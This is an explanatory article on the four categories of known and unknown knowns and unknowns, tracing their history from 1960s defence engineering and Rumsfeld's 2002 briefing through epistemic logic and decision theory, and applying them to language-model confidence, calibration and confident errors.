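# Known and unknown unknowns as categories of ignorance in AI models

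## The four categories and where they came from

Known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns are four categories that sort what an agent knows and does not know by whether the agent is aware of it. Donald Rumsfeld, then United States Secretary of Defense, made the last phrase famous when he used it at a press briefing in 2002, but engineers and defence officials had been using it since at least the 1960s. Researchers now apply the labels to neural networks, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs can give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one, a familiar fault that the labels seem well suited to describe.

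The four categories come from two yes/no questions. The first is whether an agent knows the answer to a given question about the world (first-order knowledge), and the second is whether it knows whether it knows (second-order knowledge). For example, a woman knows that Paris is the capital of France and knows that she knows it, so this is a known known. Next Saturday's lottery numbers are a known unknown, because she knows that she doesn't know them. When a friend asks who taught her chemistry at school, she says she has no idea, but she remembers the name as soon as the friend mentions a moustache. The name was an unknown known. The capital of Australia is an unknown unknown for her, because she is certain that it is Sydney and doesn't know that she is missing the right answer, Canberra.

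### Applying the table to a language model

Applying the same four categories to a language model requires a way to test what it knows, because researchers can't simply ask a model whether it knows something and trust the reply.

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or part of a word. Software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Engineers call this picking "sampling", and because of it one question can bring different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what comes before it:

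P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If the model gives "Can" a probability of 0.90 and then "berra" 0.99, the answer "Canberra" has a probability of about 0.89.

Confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its answer being right. Researchers can estimate it from the model's probabilities, either by computing the product above or by sampling the same question twenty times and counting how many answers agree. They can also ask the model to put its confidence into words, such as "I am 80% sure". This stated figure is itself generated text, so it can differ from the estimate based on the model's probabilities. Both methods have flaws. The product, for example, gives the probability of one wording, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" split the probability of the same answer.

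A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. A model that gets half of a set of questions right and reports 50% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated over that set, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are right. Second-order knowledge also requires confidence to be higher on the right answers than on the wrong ones.

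A model abstains when it declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Low confidence is one reason to abstain, but incentives also matter. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and an abstention earns nothing. Answering then raises the expected score only when confidence is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% if a wrong answer loses one point and 75% if it loses three. If wrong answers lose nothing, guessing never lowers the expected score. Two models with the same knowledge, trained under different penalties, could therefore abstain at very different rates.

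With these terms the table looks as follows. The model's entries are inventions for illustration.

| Category | Knows the answer? | Knows whether it knows? | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | Names Paris as the capital of France and is sure of it | Answers "Paris" at 99% confidence, a level at which its answers are nearly always right |
| Known unknown | No | Yes | Says she cannot know next Saturday's lottery numbers | Abstains on a lottery draw held after its training data end |
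| Unknown known | Yes | No | Recalls a teacher's name only after a hint | Answers "I don't know" to a question about a bridge's designer, then gives the right name when the prompt mentions the city |
| Unknown unknown | No | No | Is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia | Gives a wrong birth year for a minor poet at 97% confidence |

Sorting knowledge into the four categories takes judgment, even when the knower is a person. *What do you know?* (Welsh, 2019) argues that the division is much less crisp than it looks, because what a person knows depends on what comes to mind at the time. Someone asked to list all the reasons a car might not start will probably omit causes they would have named on another day, such as an empty tank. When that person then judges how likely each cause is, Welsh counts the empty tank as an unknown unknown, even though the person knows, in another sense,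 that cars need petrol. It could equally be classed as an unknown known. Both classifications are defensible because they apply to different items: the general fact that cars need petrol, which is in the person's memory, and the chance that a lack of petrol is the problem today, which the person never considers. For a language model, recall depends on the wording of the prompt, so a fact can move from one category to another without any change to the model.

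The categories also depend on what counts as knowing. One commenter on Welsh's post describes asking classes of undergraduates how many of them know that the Earth isn't flat. Almost all of them raise their hands, but nearly all lower them when asked how many could prove it. Someone evaluating a model has to set a similar, numerical bar, deciding how much confidence counts as knowing and whether one right answer is enough or the model has to produce it in nineteen samples out of twenty.

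### History of the terms

All four categories appear in a medieval Arabic epigram about four kinds of men, which the theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) credits to al-Khalil ibn Ahmad. In it, the man who knows but does not know that he knows is asleep and should be woken.

The Johari window resembles the table of knowns and unknowns but classifies knowledge differently. The American psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised it in 1955, and named it after their first names, to help people understand their own behaviour and how others see it. One axis is whether a person knows of some piece of his own behaviour, feeling or motivation, and the other is whether other people know of it. The four cells are open (both know), blind (only others know), hidden (only the person knows) and unknown (nobody does). The window does not record whether a person is aware of his own knowledge or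 ignorance. A man who has no inkling that his colleagues find him curt belongs in the blind cell, and so does a man who wonders what his colleagues think of his manner but has never asked, although only the second man's ignorance is a known unknown.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" had appeared in print by 1950, in a remark about research in sociology, and the chemist Melvin Calvin used it in a commencement address in 1962. It took hold in weapons procurement. In 1968 Lieutenant General William Bunker sorted the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and by August 1969 *Fortune* had used the shorthand "unk-unks" in a headline about Lockheed. Gilbert Fitzhugh, who chaired a presidential panel on defence, explained the term to the Senate Armed Services Committee of the Ninety-Second Congress (1971–73), in testimony that Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place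 a price on an unknown* (2021) quotes. Fitzhugh said that research engineers can plan from experience for some kinds of unknowns, but that there always seem to be surprises too. He worried that nobody can put a price on such surprises in advance, especially when a development may take ten years. A consulting engineer made the same distinction at a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining in 1979. The engineer described known unknowns as conditions that one can foresee but not quantify, and unknown unknowns as conditions that no earlier experience or theory gives reason to expect.

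For these engineers, an unknown unknown was something that had not occurred to anybody. The philosopher Ann Kerwin put being wrong about a familiar question in a separate category, error. Her "map of ignorance", which SysCoI's *Taxonomies of the unknown* reproduces and dates to about 1983, has six domains: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, errors, unknown knowns, taboos and denials. Errors are things people think they know but don't, taboos are forbidden knowledge, and denials are things too painful to know. In *None too solid* (1993), a paper on ignorance in medicine, Kerwin distinguishes all six and equates unknown knowns with tacit knowing, which is knowledge a person uses but can't put into words.

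Others used these categories before Rumsfeld did. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he writes that he first heard a variant of the three terms in the late 1990s from William R. Graham, a former NASA administrator, when both men sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats. Some intelligence briefers there had no information about a possible activity and inferred that it was not happening, so they underestimated other countries' missiles. Rumsfeld used the three terms in a speech in 2000, and a memo dated 21 May, apparently of 2001, lists them as a topic for discussion. The memo appears in his *Evidence of absence* (2011).

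On 12 February 2002 a journalist told Rumsfeld that reports showed no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. He answered by distinguishing known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and called the last category the difficult one. In the memoir his examples are, respectively, gravity, the exact extent of Iran's nuclear programme, and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US Department of Defense's transcript, *Defense Secretary Rumsfeld Press Conference, June 6* (2002), records him repeating the three categories at NATO headquarters in June 2002. He added that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which he considered another way of saying the same thing.

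This is a slightly different idea. Someone who looks for evidence of a link and finds none already has the possible link in mind, so whether it exists is a known unknown. The journalist's question in February was about a known unknown of this kind, though Rumsfeld's reply became the most quoted use of "unknown unknowns". Rumsfeld explains in the memoir that he was setting aside the substance of the question to make a larger point about the limits of knowledge, and that point stands.

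The three categories leave one cell of the table empty. The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek filled it in 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public. His *What Donald Rumsfeld Doesn't Know That He Knows About Torture* calls the missing category the "unknown knowns" and identifies it with the Freudian unconscious. He argues that the real danger in Iraq came more from the disavowed beliefs and practices that Americans "pretend not to know about" than from threats nobody had foreseen. (Žižek misdates Rumsfeld's remark to March 2003, and to February 2003 in *Between Two Deaths*, the version published in the London Review of Books.) The social scientist Steve Rayner also noticed the gap, and *Unknown Knowns*, in Issues in Science and Technology, follows him in treating the fourth category as the most interesting.

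Žižek's unknown known is very different from the forgotten chemistry teacher. Pretending not to know something takes some awareness of it, so his examples are closer to Kerwin's denials than to her tacit knowing. Rumsfeld himself defines the term in two ways in Errol Morris's documentary *The Unknown Known* (2013). He first defines it as things you think you know but turn out not to have known, and towards the end of the film as things you know without knowing that you do. The first definition describes an error, which counts as an unknown unknown in the table.

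### Two senses of "unknown unknown"

The four-cell version in use today is in part a compression of Kerwin's six domains. In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Smithson presents a two-by-two table adapted from Kerwin's 1993 paper. It adds known knowns and has no separate place for errors, taboos or denials. Smithson recognizes how this affects the last cell, unknown unknowns, and divides it again. He thinks the most important distinction within it is probably between matters that people mistakenly think they know about and matters that they are entirely unaware of.

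He calls the first kind a false conviction. It may be about a fact, as when someone believes that a tomato is a vegetable and learns from a botanist friend that it is a fruit. It may also be about one's own knowledge, as when a man is convinced that he understands compound interest until somebody asks him to explain it. Even a careful person can hold a false conviction. Replying to a reader, Welsh gives the example of looking at a clock that stopped an hour ago at two in the afternoon. Because clocks are generally reliable, it is reasonable to believe that it is two o'clock, although it is actually three. To the person looking at the clock, this false belief is no different from a known known.

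The counterpart in a language model is the confident error, a wrong answer that the model gives with confidence above some stated threshold, such as 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated model can make confident errors. If it gives a thousand answers at 95% confidence, about fifty will be wrong. Confident errors are therefore evidence of poor calibration only if there are more of them than the stated confidence allows.

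The second kind is unawareness, in which the agent does not have the possibility in mind at all and so holds no belief about it, true or false. Unawareness also differs from uncertainty, a word economists since Frank Knight have used for events whose probabilities are unknown. Siobhan Bourke and Emily Lancsar, writing on the blog i2Insights, extend "uncertainty" to unforeseen events as well. Suppose a model lists five possible reasons why the car will not start and leaves out the empty tank. Every sentence in the list may be true, and there is no confidence figure to inspect for the missing cause.

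An agent cannot report either kind of ignorance in itself while it lasts. Smithson recommends keeping track of who lacks the answer, who is unaware of that lack and who is making the claim. The woman with the false belief about Sydney cannot sensibly add that it is false, and someone who has never thought of the empty tank cannot name it as the thing she has overlooked. Other people can point out both. Tyson Browning, also on i2Insights, observes that investigators of disasters and cost overruns commonly find that somebody on the project knew the crucial fact but it never reached the people in charge.

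The two kinds need different tests, however. To find confident errors in a model, an evaluator needs questions, correct answers and a measure of confidence. This procedure doesn't work for unawareness, because the question mentions what the model failed to consider. Welsh notes that an unknown unknown becomes a known unknown as soon as anyone thinks of an example. If an evaluator asks whether the tank might be empty, the model will probably give a sensible answer about petrol, even if it would not have raised the possibility itself. To detect the omission, the evaluator has to ask an open question and already know what a full list would contain.

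## The logic of knowledge and ignorance about oneself

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, gives a way to write the four categories as formulas and work out which can occur. Let p be any statement, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and let Kp mean that the agent knows that p. Then KKp means that the agent knows that it knows p. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so ¬K¬p means that the agent does not know p to be false.

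An unknown known is then Kp ∧ ¬KKp. For the two kinds of unknown, later logicians have taken their definitions from the philosopher Kit Fine (2017), in *Ignorance of ignorance*. An agent is ignorant whether p when it knows neither p nor its opposite:

Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p

If the agent knows that Ip holds, p is a known unknown. If Ip holds and the agent does not know it, Fine calls the state "Rumsfeld ignorance", written Ip ∧ ¬K(Ip).

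This formula covers both states that Smithson separates, false conviction and unawareness. The woman who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia does not know that Canberra is. She also does not know that Canberra isn't the capital, because nobody can know something false, and she does not know that she is ignorant. The same is true of a man who has never heard of Australia. Graziani and Fano (2020), in *A working hypothesis for the logic of radical ignorance*, object that nested knowledge operators handle ignorance of ignorance badly, and argue that an adequate account also needs a notion of disbelief. Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri therefore use belief as well as knowledge in *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic*. With a belief operator, false conviction is easy to express as the agent believing q when q is false. Unawareness needs other formal tools,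 such as the state-space models that economists use.

### The axioms and the cells they empty

Logicians interpret K using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. A world v is accessible from a world w if v is compatible with everything the agent knows in w. Kp is true at w if p is true at every world accessible from w.

Two worlds are enough to model the woman's mistake about Sydney. In the actual world, the capital is Canberra, but she is convinced that it is Sydney. In the second world, the capital is Sydney and she knows it. Nothing she knows in the actual world rules out the second, so the second is accessible from the actual one. The actual world is not accessible from the second, because there she knows that Sydney is the capital and can rule out any world where it isn't. So in the actual world she is ignorant of whether Sydney is the capital, but she doesn't know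 that she is ignorant.

Three axioms determine which of the four cells can have anything in them. Under factivity, whatever an agent knows is true (Kp → p). Under positive introspection, which philosophers call the KK principle, an agent that knows something knows that it knows it (Kp → KKp). Under negative introspection, an agent that does not know something knows that it does not (¬Kp → K¬Kp). The system T has only factivity, S4 adds positive introspection, and S5 adds negative introspection to both.

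| Category | Formula | In T | In S4 | In S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Kp ∧ KKp | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Known unknown | Ip ∧ K(Ip) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Unknown known | Kp ∧ ¬KKp | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Unknown unknown | Ip ∧ ¬K(Ip) | Possible | Possible | Impossible |

The KK principle is the claim that there are no unknown knowns, so S4 rules them out. S5 also rules out unknown unknowns. Suppose an agent is ignorant whether p, so that it knows neither p nor not-p. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know p and that it does not know not-p. It therefore knows that it is ignorant whether p, which makes p a known unknown. All four categories can have members only in a logic weaker than S4, such as T.

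Negative introspection is easy to reject, since anyone who can be convinced of a falsehood is a counterexample, but the KK principle has serious defenders.

### Does knowing imply knowing that one knows?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs the best-known defence of the principle, by the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka. It relies on a strong concept of knowledge, on which a person knows p only if her evidence is conclusive, meaning that no further inquiry could give her a reason to stop believing p. If her evidence left open the possibility that she does not know p, further inquiry could reveal that she doesn't. That would be a reason to stop believing p, so her evidence would not be conclusive. Conclusive evidence must therefore also rule out that she lacks knowledge, which puts her in a position to know that she knows p.

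Hintikka claimed the KK principle only for the strong concept of knowledge. He could accept that animals and small children know things in the everyday sense without having any concept of knowledge. He also thought the strong concept set unrealistically high standards. Some accounts of everyday knowledge give little reason to accept the KK principle. Reliabilists, for example, hold that knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process. A person may know nothing about the process that produced her belief, and so be unable to tell that the belief is knowledge.

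The British philosopher Timothy Williamson has a more general argument against the principle. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are. If the KK principle is true, knowing is luminous. Williamson argues that no condition that a person can gain or lose gradually is luminous, and he starts with a condition that looks like an excellent candidate, feeling cold. A woman feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. She attends to how she feels all morning, but cannot notice any change within a single millisecond. The argument has four premises:

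1. At dawn she feels cold.
2. At noon she does not feel cold.
3. If she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, then she does feel cold at the next.
4. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever she feels cold she knows it, because she is paying attention.

The third premise rests on the safety principle that a belief is knowledge only if it is true in all sufficiently similar cases. Two moments a millisecond apart are extremely similar. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever she feels cold at one millisecond, she knows it (premise 4), so she feels cold at the next (premise 3). If dawn is at six, repeating this step about 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. That contradicts the second premise, so feeling cold is not luminous.

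The same reasoning applies to knowledge, which can fade just as gradually. As somebody slowly forgets a former colleague's surname, there must be a moment when she knows the name but is not in a position to know that she does, and at that moment the name is an unknown known.

Some philosophers reply that feeling cold is identical with believing that one feels cold. If so, the belief could not be false, and the third premise loses its support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not rescue the KK principle, because people can believe that they know something when they don't. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, among others, give a more promising reply, which is that the safety principle is false. In their example, a man drinks a glass of pure water beside a person who has just won the lottery. Had she lost, as she very nearly did, she would have slipped an undetectable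 toxin into his glass. He seems to know that the water is pure, even though his belief could easily have been false. This is a good counterexample to the general principle, but it may not undermine the third premise, which compares two moments of one morning during which the feelings and judgment of the woman in the original example hardly change.

Williamson also has a version aimed directly at the KK principle. Mr Magoo, named after a short-sighted cartoon character, looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He knows that it is not 3 inches tall. He also knows that his eyesight is too poor to judge heights to the inch, so that if the tree were 4 inches tall, he would not know that it wasn't 3. By the KK principle, he knows that he does know it isn't 3, so he can deduce that it isn't 4. Repeating this inch by inch, he comes to "know" that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which is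 false. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) replies that the premise about his eyesight is ambiguous and, properly stated, no longer supports the argument. A defender of the KK principle could instead reject the argument's assumption that Magoo gains knowledge by each of more than six hundred deductions.

### Knowing a case of one's own ignorance

No agent can know that a particular statement p is one of its own unknown unknowns, whether or not the KK principle holds. In symbols, K(Ip ∧ ¬K(Ip)) cannot be true.

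1. An agent that knows two things together knows each of them. It therefore knows that it is ignorant whether p, K(Ip), and it knows that it does not know this, K¬K(Ip).
2. Whatever an agent knows is true. From K¬K(Ip) it follows that ¬K(Ip).
3. The agent therefore both knows and does not know that it is ignorant whether p, which is a contradiction.

Informally, to know of the case, the model would have to know that it was ignorant of p, and p would then be a known unknown. The proof uses factivity and the splitting of a conjunction but no introspection axiom, so it holds in T as well as in S4. It is a special case of the result, published by the logician Frederic Fitch in 1963, that nobody can know a truth of the form "p, and I don't know that p".

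Fine extends the result to second-order ignorance, written IIp, in which an agent does not know whether it is ignorant whether p. This state seems very ordinary. For example, a woman asked who taught her chemistry may well answer that she isn't sure whether she knows. Fine proves that in S4 no agent can know that it is in this state.

1. In S4 an agent that knows p also knows that it knows p, and so knows that it is not ignorant. An agent that cannot tell whether it is ignorant must therefore really be ignorant (IIp → Ip).
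2. Such an agent also does not know that it is ignorant, since that is part of what IIp means. Second-order ignorance thus implies Rumsfeld ignorance. The converse holds too: an agent that is ignorant cannot know that it isn't, so if it also fails to know that it is, it is second-order ignorant.
3. An agent that knew of its second-order ignorance could follow these steps and would know that it was Rumsfeld-ignorant, which is impossible.

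If S4 described the woman correctly, her answer would be self-defeating. Having noticed that she isn't sure whether she knows the name, she could conclude that she doesn't, because if she did, she would know that she did. But people in her position often remember the name a minute later, so S4 describes them poorly. The faulty step is the inference from not being sure that she knows the name to not knowing it, which is the only step that uses the KK principle. Fine also shows that in T an agent can consistently know of its own second-order ignorance. In T, this ignorance includes unknown knowns as well as unknown unknowns, and an agent can know that it is in one of these two categories without knowing which.

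S4 also has the odd consequence that an agent that is second-order ignorant is ignorant of its second-order ignorance, ignorant of that ignorance too, and so on without end. This leaves only three possibilities: the agent is not ignorant, it is ignorant and knows it, or it is ignorant at every level. Fine compares the last to "a black hole from which there is no epistemic escape". Jie Fan (2026), in *Fitchean Ignorance and First-order Ignorance*, shows that neighbourhood semantics, a more general framework than accessible worlds, can avoid this, since the higher orders no longer reduce to the second.

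In an earlier paper Fan (2025), in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, raises a different objection, that Rumsfeld ignorance is not a separate notion at all. One can define it with the operator I alone, by a formula that Fan credits to Yanjing Wang:

Rumsfeld ignorance of p = Ip ∧ (IIp ∨ I(p → Ip))

Here ∨ means "or" and p → Ip means "if p is true, then the agent is ignorant whether p". If an agent is Rumsfeld-ignorant, it can access some world where it is not ignorant whether p. If it can also access a world where it is ignorant whether p, it is second-order ignorant. If it cannot, it can still access one world where p is true and another where p is false, because it is ignorant whether p. The statement p → Ip is false at the first world and true at the second, so the agent is ignorant whether p → Ip is true. This last case can arise only if K is not factive, as when K stands for mere belief.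 For knowledge, being Rumsfeld-ignorant means being both first-order and second-order ignorant.

The definition makes some of Fine's results trivial, which Fan considers undesirable. The proposed repair uses two accessibility relations, one for ignorance whether p and a more demanding one for knowing that one is ignorant. Second-order ignorance then no longer follows from Rumsfeld ignorance, because an agent may know of its ignorance by the laxer standard but not by the stricter one. An agent still cannot know that it is Rumsfeld ignorant, assuming only that the stricter kind of knowledge is factive. Two standards suit language models fairly well, since evaluators usually use one test for a model's answers and another for its awareness of what it knows.

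### Unknown unknowns in general and in other agents

The proof concerns a particular statement that the agent can identify. An agent can still know that she has an unknown unknown without being able to say what it is. Suppose there is a hidden whole number, with no upper limit, and whatever the number is, the agent knows only that it is at least that large. If the number is 7, she knows that it is at least 7 but not whether it is at least 8. She does not know that she is ignorant of this, because for all she knows the number is 8, in which case she would know that it was at least 8. Similar reasoning applies whatever the number is, so if she understands the set-up, she knows that she has an unknown unknown, but she cannot say whether it concerns 8, 9 or 900.

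This example obeys all the rules of S4, but it works only if the number has no upper limit. If the number could be at most 10, she would know it exactly at 10 and have no unknown unknowns. At 7 she could not rule out that it is 10, so she could not know that she has any. Fine proves more generally that in S4 no agent can know that it is second-order ignorant about at least one statement on a finite list. That is a strong restriction. If someone is sure of her answers to a hundred quiz questions, and each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that she has made at least one mistake is over 99%. Most people would say that she knows there is a mistake somewhere. A defender of S4 has to reply that a mistake is only very probable, while T allows her to know there is one.

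A second agent can know the particular case. The woman's friend, who owns an atlas, can know that she is ignorant whether Canberra is the capital and that she does not know she is ignorant. If K₁ and I₁ stand for the woman's knowledge and ignorance, and K₂ for the friend's knowledge, this is written K₂(I₁p ∧ ¬K₁(I₁p)). Splitting this gives K₂(I₁p) and ¬K₁(I₁p), which don't contradict each other because they are about different people's knowledge. But if the friend tells the woman this and she believes him, it stops being true, because she is no longer ignorant. A researcher with an answer key is in the same position as the friend when studying a language model.

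Carrara and colleagues rely on the same separation in *We Don't Know We Don't Know*, a reply to Fine. They argue that an assertion of Rumsfeld ignorance can be justified even though nobody can know of their own Rumsfeld ignorance. In their logic, an assertion is justified if a proof of its content exists, whether or not anyone ever comes to know the proof. The asserter is an idealised subject, while the knower is an ordinary inquirer. They concede that it would be puzzling if the two were the same person, who would then have a proof of something and also a proof that he did not know it.

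Carrara and colleagues conclude that Fine's limits are an artefact of his formal system. This may be true of the S4 result, which needs the KK principle, but the proof for Rumsfeld ignorance needs hardly any formal system. Their examples from science do not help much either. One is what, if anything, lies beyond the observable universe, and the other is how the brain processes smells. Scientists can name both gaps, so both are known unknowns.

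### How far real agents fit the logic

Even T, the weakest of the three systems, assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that knows the rules of arithmetic would therefore know the factors of every number, and one that knows the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win. No person meets this assumption, and neither does a language model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in an equivalent one.

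For a real agent, K is better read as describing what follows from the agent's information, whether or not the agent has drawn the conclusion. On this reading, a person "knows" the factors of 9,797 before she has worked them out. In everyday terms, the factors seem more like an unknown known, or something she doesn't know yet, but the logic can't distinguish this from knowing them in the ordinary sense.

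The results depend on the idealisation to different degrees. Fine's theorem about second-order ignorance assumes an agent that reasons from one state to another and satisfies the KK principle, so it may not apply to any actual person or program. The proof about Rumsfeld ignorance assumes far less. Any agent that cannot know falsehoods, and that knows both parts of any conjunction it knows, will be unable to identify its own unknown unknowns, however badly it reasons otherwise.

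## Decision theory: unknown probabilities and unforeseen possibilities

Decision theory studies how an agent chooses, or should choose, when it does not know what will happen. The economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty falls entirely within the known unknowns, though it is easy to mistake for an early version of the distinction between known and unknown unknowns. The engineers who talked about "unk-unks" in the 1960s were worried about unforeseen possibilities, which decision theorists had barely begun to model.

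A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces what Knight called risk, because she can calculate the probability of each number, while somebody who starts an entirely new kind of business faces what he called uncertainty. According to Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Knight thought that numerical probabilities don't apply when the decision maker has no statistical frequencies to go on. John Maynard Keynes held a similar view. His examples in 1937 included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later, for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability. Both were still known unknowns, because Keynes could name the questions.

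| What the decision maker has | Usual name | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possibility, with known probabilities | Risk | A bet on a fair die | Known unknown |
| Every possibility, without agreed probabilities | Uncertainty or ambiguity | A draw from an urn whose mix of colours is secret | Known unknown |
| A list with a possibility missing | Unawareness | Plans for a house whose owner never thought of local rules on driveways | Unknown unknown |

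Only the last row matches "unknown unknown" in the sense of a question that nobody has asked.

People treat the first two rows differently, and Ellsberg's urn is the classic demonstration. In Econport's version, the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player wins $100 if her bet matches the ball she draws. Most people choose a bet on red over a bet on black, but most also choose a bet on "black or yellow" over a bet on "red or yellow".

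No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that P(red) > P(black). The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red).

Ellsberg regarded this behaviour as deliberate and orderly. On his account, many people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. Suppose a player's best guess is 30 black balls and 30 yellow, but when a bet relies on just one of these colours, she acts as if there were only 25 balls of that colour. She then prefers red (30 chances in 90) to black (25), and "black or yellow" (60) to "red or yellow" (55), as most people do.

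The player knows which three colours are in the urn and that between 0 and 60 of the balls are black, so she can state exactly what she doesn't know. A green ball would be a different kind of surprise, because green was not among the possibilities she had considered.

### Savage's small worlds

The standard theory of choice has no place for the green ball. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage described a decision by its states, acts and consequences. A state is a way the world might be that settles everything relevant to the decision, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. There are two states, "good" and "rotten", and the value of each act is

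expected utility = Σ P(state) × utility of the act's consequence in that state

The cook needs the whole list of states before she can add anything up. A state she has not thought of has no term in the sum, which is different from having a probability of zero. Learning can't add the missing state, because Bayesian updating only removes the states that the evidence rules out and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

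Savage knew that nobody lists every way the world might be. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2009) collects his remarks on "small worlds", the simplified situations to which people confine their attention. Each state of a small world corresponds to a set of states of a larger one. The cook's state "good", for example, covers both a world where one of her guests is allergic to eggs and a world where none is. Leaving out a detail does no harm if it makes no difference to the best choice, but a guest's allergy makes a large difference. Savage admitted that he could give no criteria for selecting a small world, so the cook can't use his theory to find out that hers is too small.

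This framework therefore represents the two kinds of unknown unknown differently. The woman who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia can have Canberra on her list of states with a probability at or near zero, whereas someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't have it on their list at all.

### Watson and the silent night

Economists became interested in missing possibilities partly because of contracts, which cannot provide for what neither party foresees. The driveway example in the table above comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who did not foresee the problem when planning his own house. Decision theorists took up the subject long after engineers had named it. In 1998, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini knew of only five earlier papers on unforeseen contingencies (*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*).

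Dekel and colleagues ask whether weakening the usual models of knowledge is enough to let them represent unawareness. In their main example, adapted from a Sherlock Holmes story, the dog barks if a human intruder comes in the night, and the cat howls if a strange dog comes. Watson understands either noise when he hears it but draws no conclusion from silence.

| State | What happens | States that Watson considers possible |
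|---|---|---|
| a | A human intruder; the dog barks | a |
| b | A canine intruder; the cat howls | b |
| c | No intruder; silence | a, b, c |

An event is a set of states, so "there was an intruder" is {a, b}. K(E) is now the set of states in which Watson knows E, meaning that every state he considers possible there belongs to E, and ¬ means "all the other states". To find where he does not know that he does not know of a human intruder:

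1. He knows {a} only in state a, so K({a}) = {a}.
2. He does not know {a} in the other two, so ¬K({a}) = {b, c}.
3. He knows that he does not know {a} where all the states he considers possible are in {b, c}. This is true only in b, where the howling cat tells him that the intruder is a dog.
4. He therefore does not know that he does not know {a} in {a, c}.
5. The sets {b, c} and {a, c} have only c in common.

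In state c, Watson does not know that there is a human intruder and does not know that he does not know it. This violates negative introspection, which S5 requires. His ignorance persists at every higher level, because repeatedly applying "does not know" alternates between {b, c} and {a, c}, both of which contain c. One might conclude that on the silent night he is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

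The table already suggests a problem, because Watson considers state a possible in state c. Dekel and colleagues make a more precise objection. Let U(E) be the set of states in which Watson is unaware of E, and define unawareness as a lack of knowledge at every level. Then U({a}) = {c}. Watson never knows {c}, since silence leaves him with all three states, and in every state he knows that he doesn't know it, so he is aware of {c}. But {c} is the event that he is unaware of a human intruder, so on this model he is aware of exactly which possibility he is unaware of.

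### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues leave unawareness undefined and require only three things of it, to show that the problem isn't limited to one example. The sign ⊆ means that every state in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set, Ω is the set of all states, and ∅ is the empty set.

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
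- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows, of a particular event, that it is unaware of that event.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These are hard to deny if unawareness means failing to foresee something. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS in that sense. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but the question would already have made her aware of it.

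The theorem also needs a property that Watson's model and all others of its type have, called necessitation: K(Ω) = Ω. The agent always knows that some state or other is the true one. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, sets out the proof in four lines:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E).
3. ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω). By KU introspection there is no state in which the agent knows U(E), so ¬K(U(E)) is the set of all states.
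4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

U(E) is therefore empty for every event E, which means that the agent is never unaware of anything.

Giving up necessitation does not solve the problem if the agent still knows whatever follows from what it knows, so that K(E) ⊆ K(F) whenever E ⊆ F. Every event is a subset of Ω, so an agent that doesn't know Ω doesn't know anything. By the first three lines of the proof, any unaware agent doesn't know Ω. A buyer who overlooked one clause of a contract would therefore know nothing, including her own name.

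Dekel and colleagues find a three-state model without either property in which an agent is unaware of some events and knows others. The model is strange, however, because in state c the agent knows that the true state is a or c but does not know that it is a, b or c. They rule the model out with a weaker requirement, that an agent aware of a statement p knows obvious truths about it, such as "if p, then p". Under this requirement, an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

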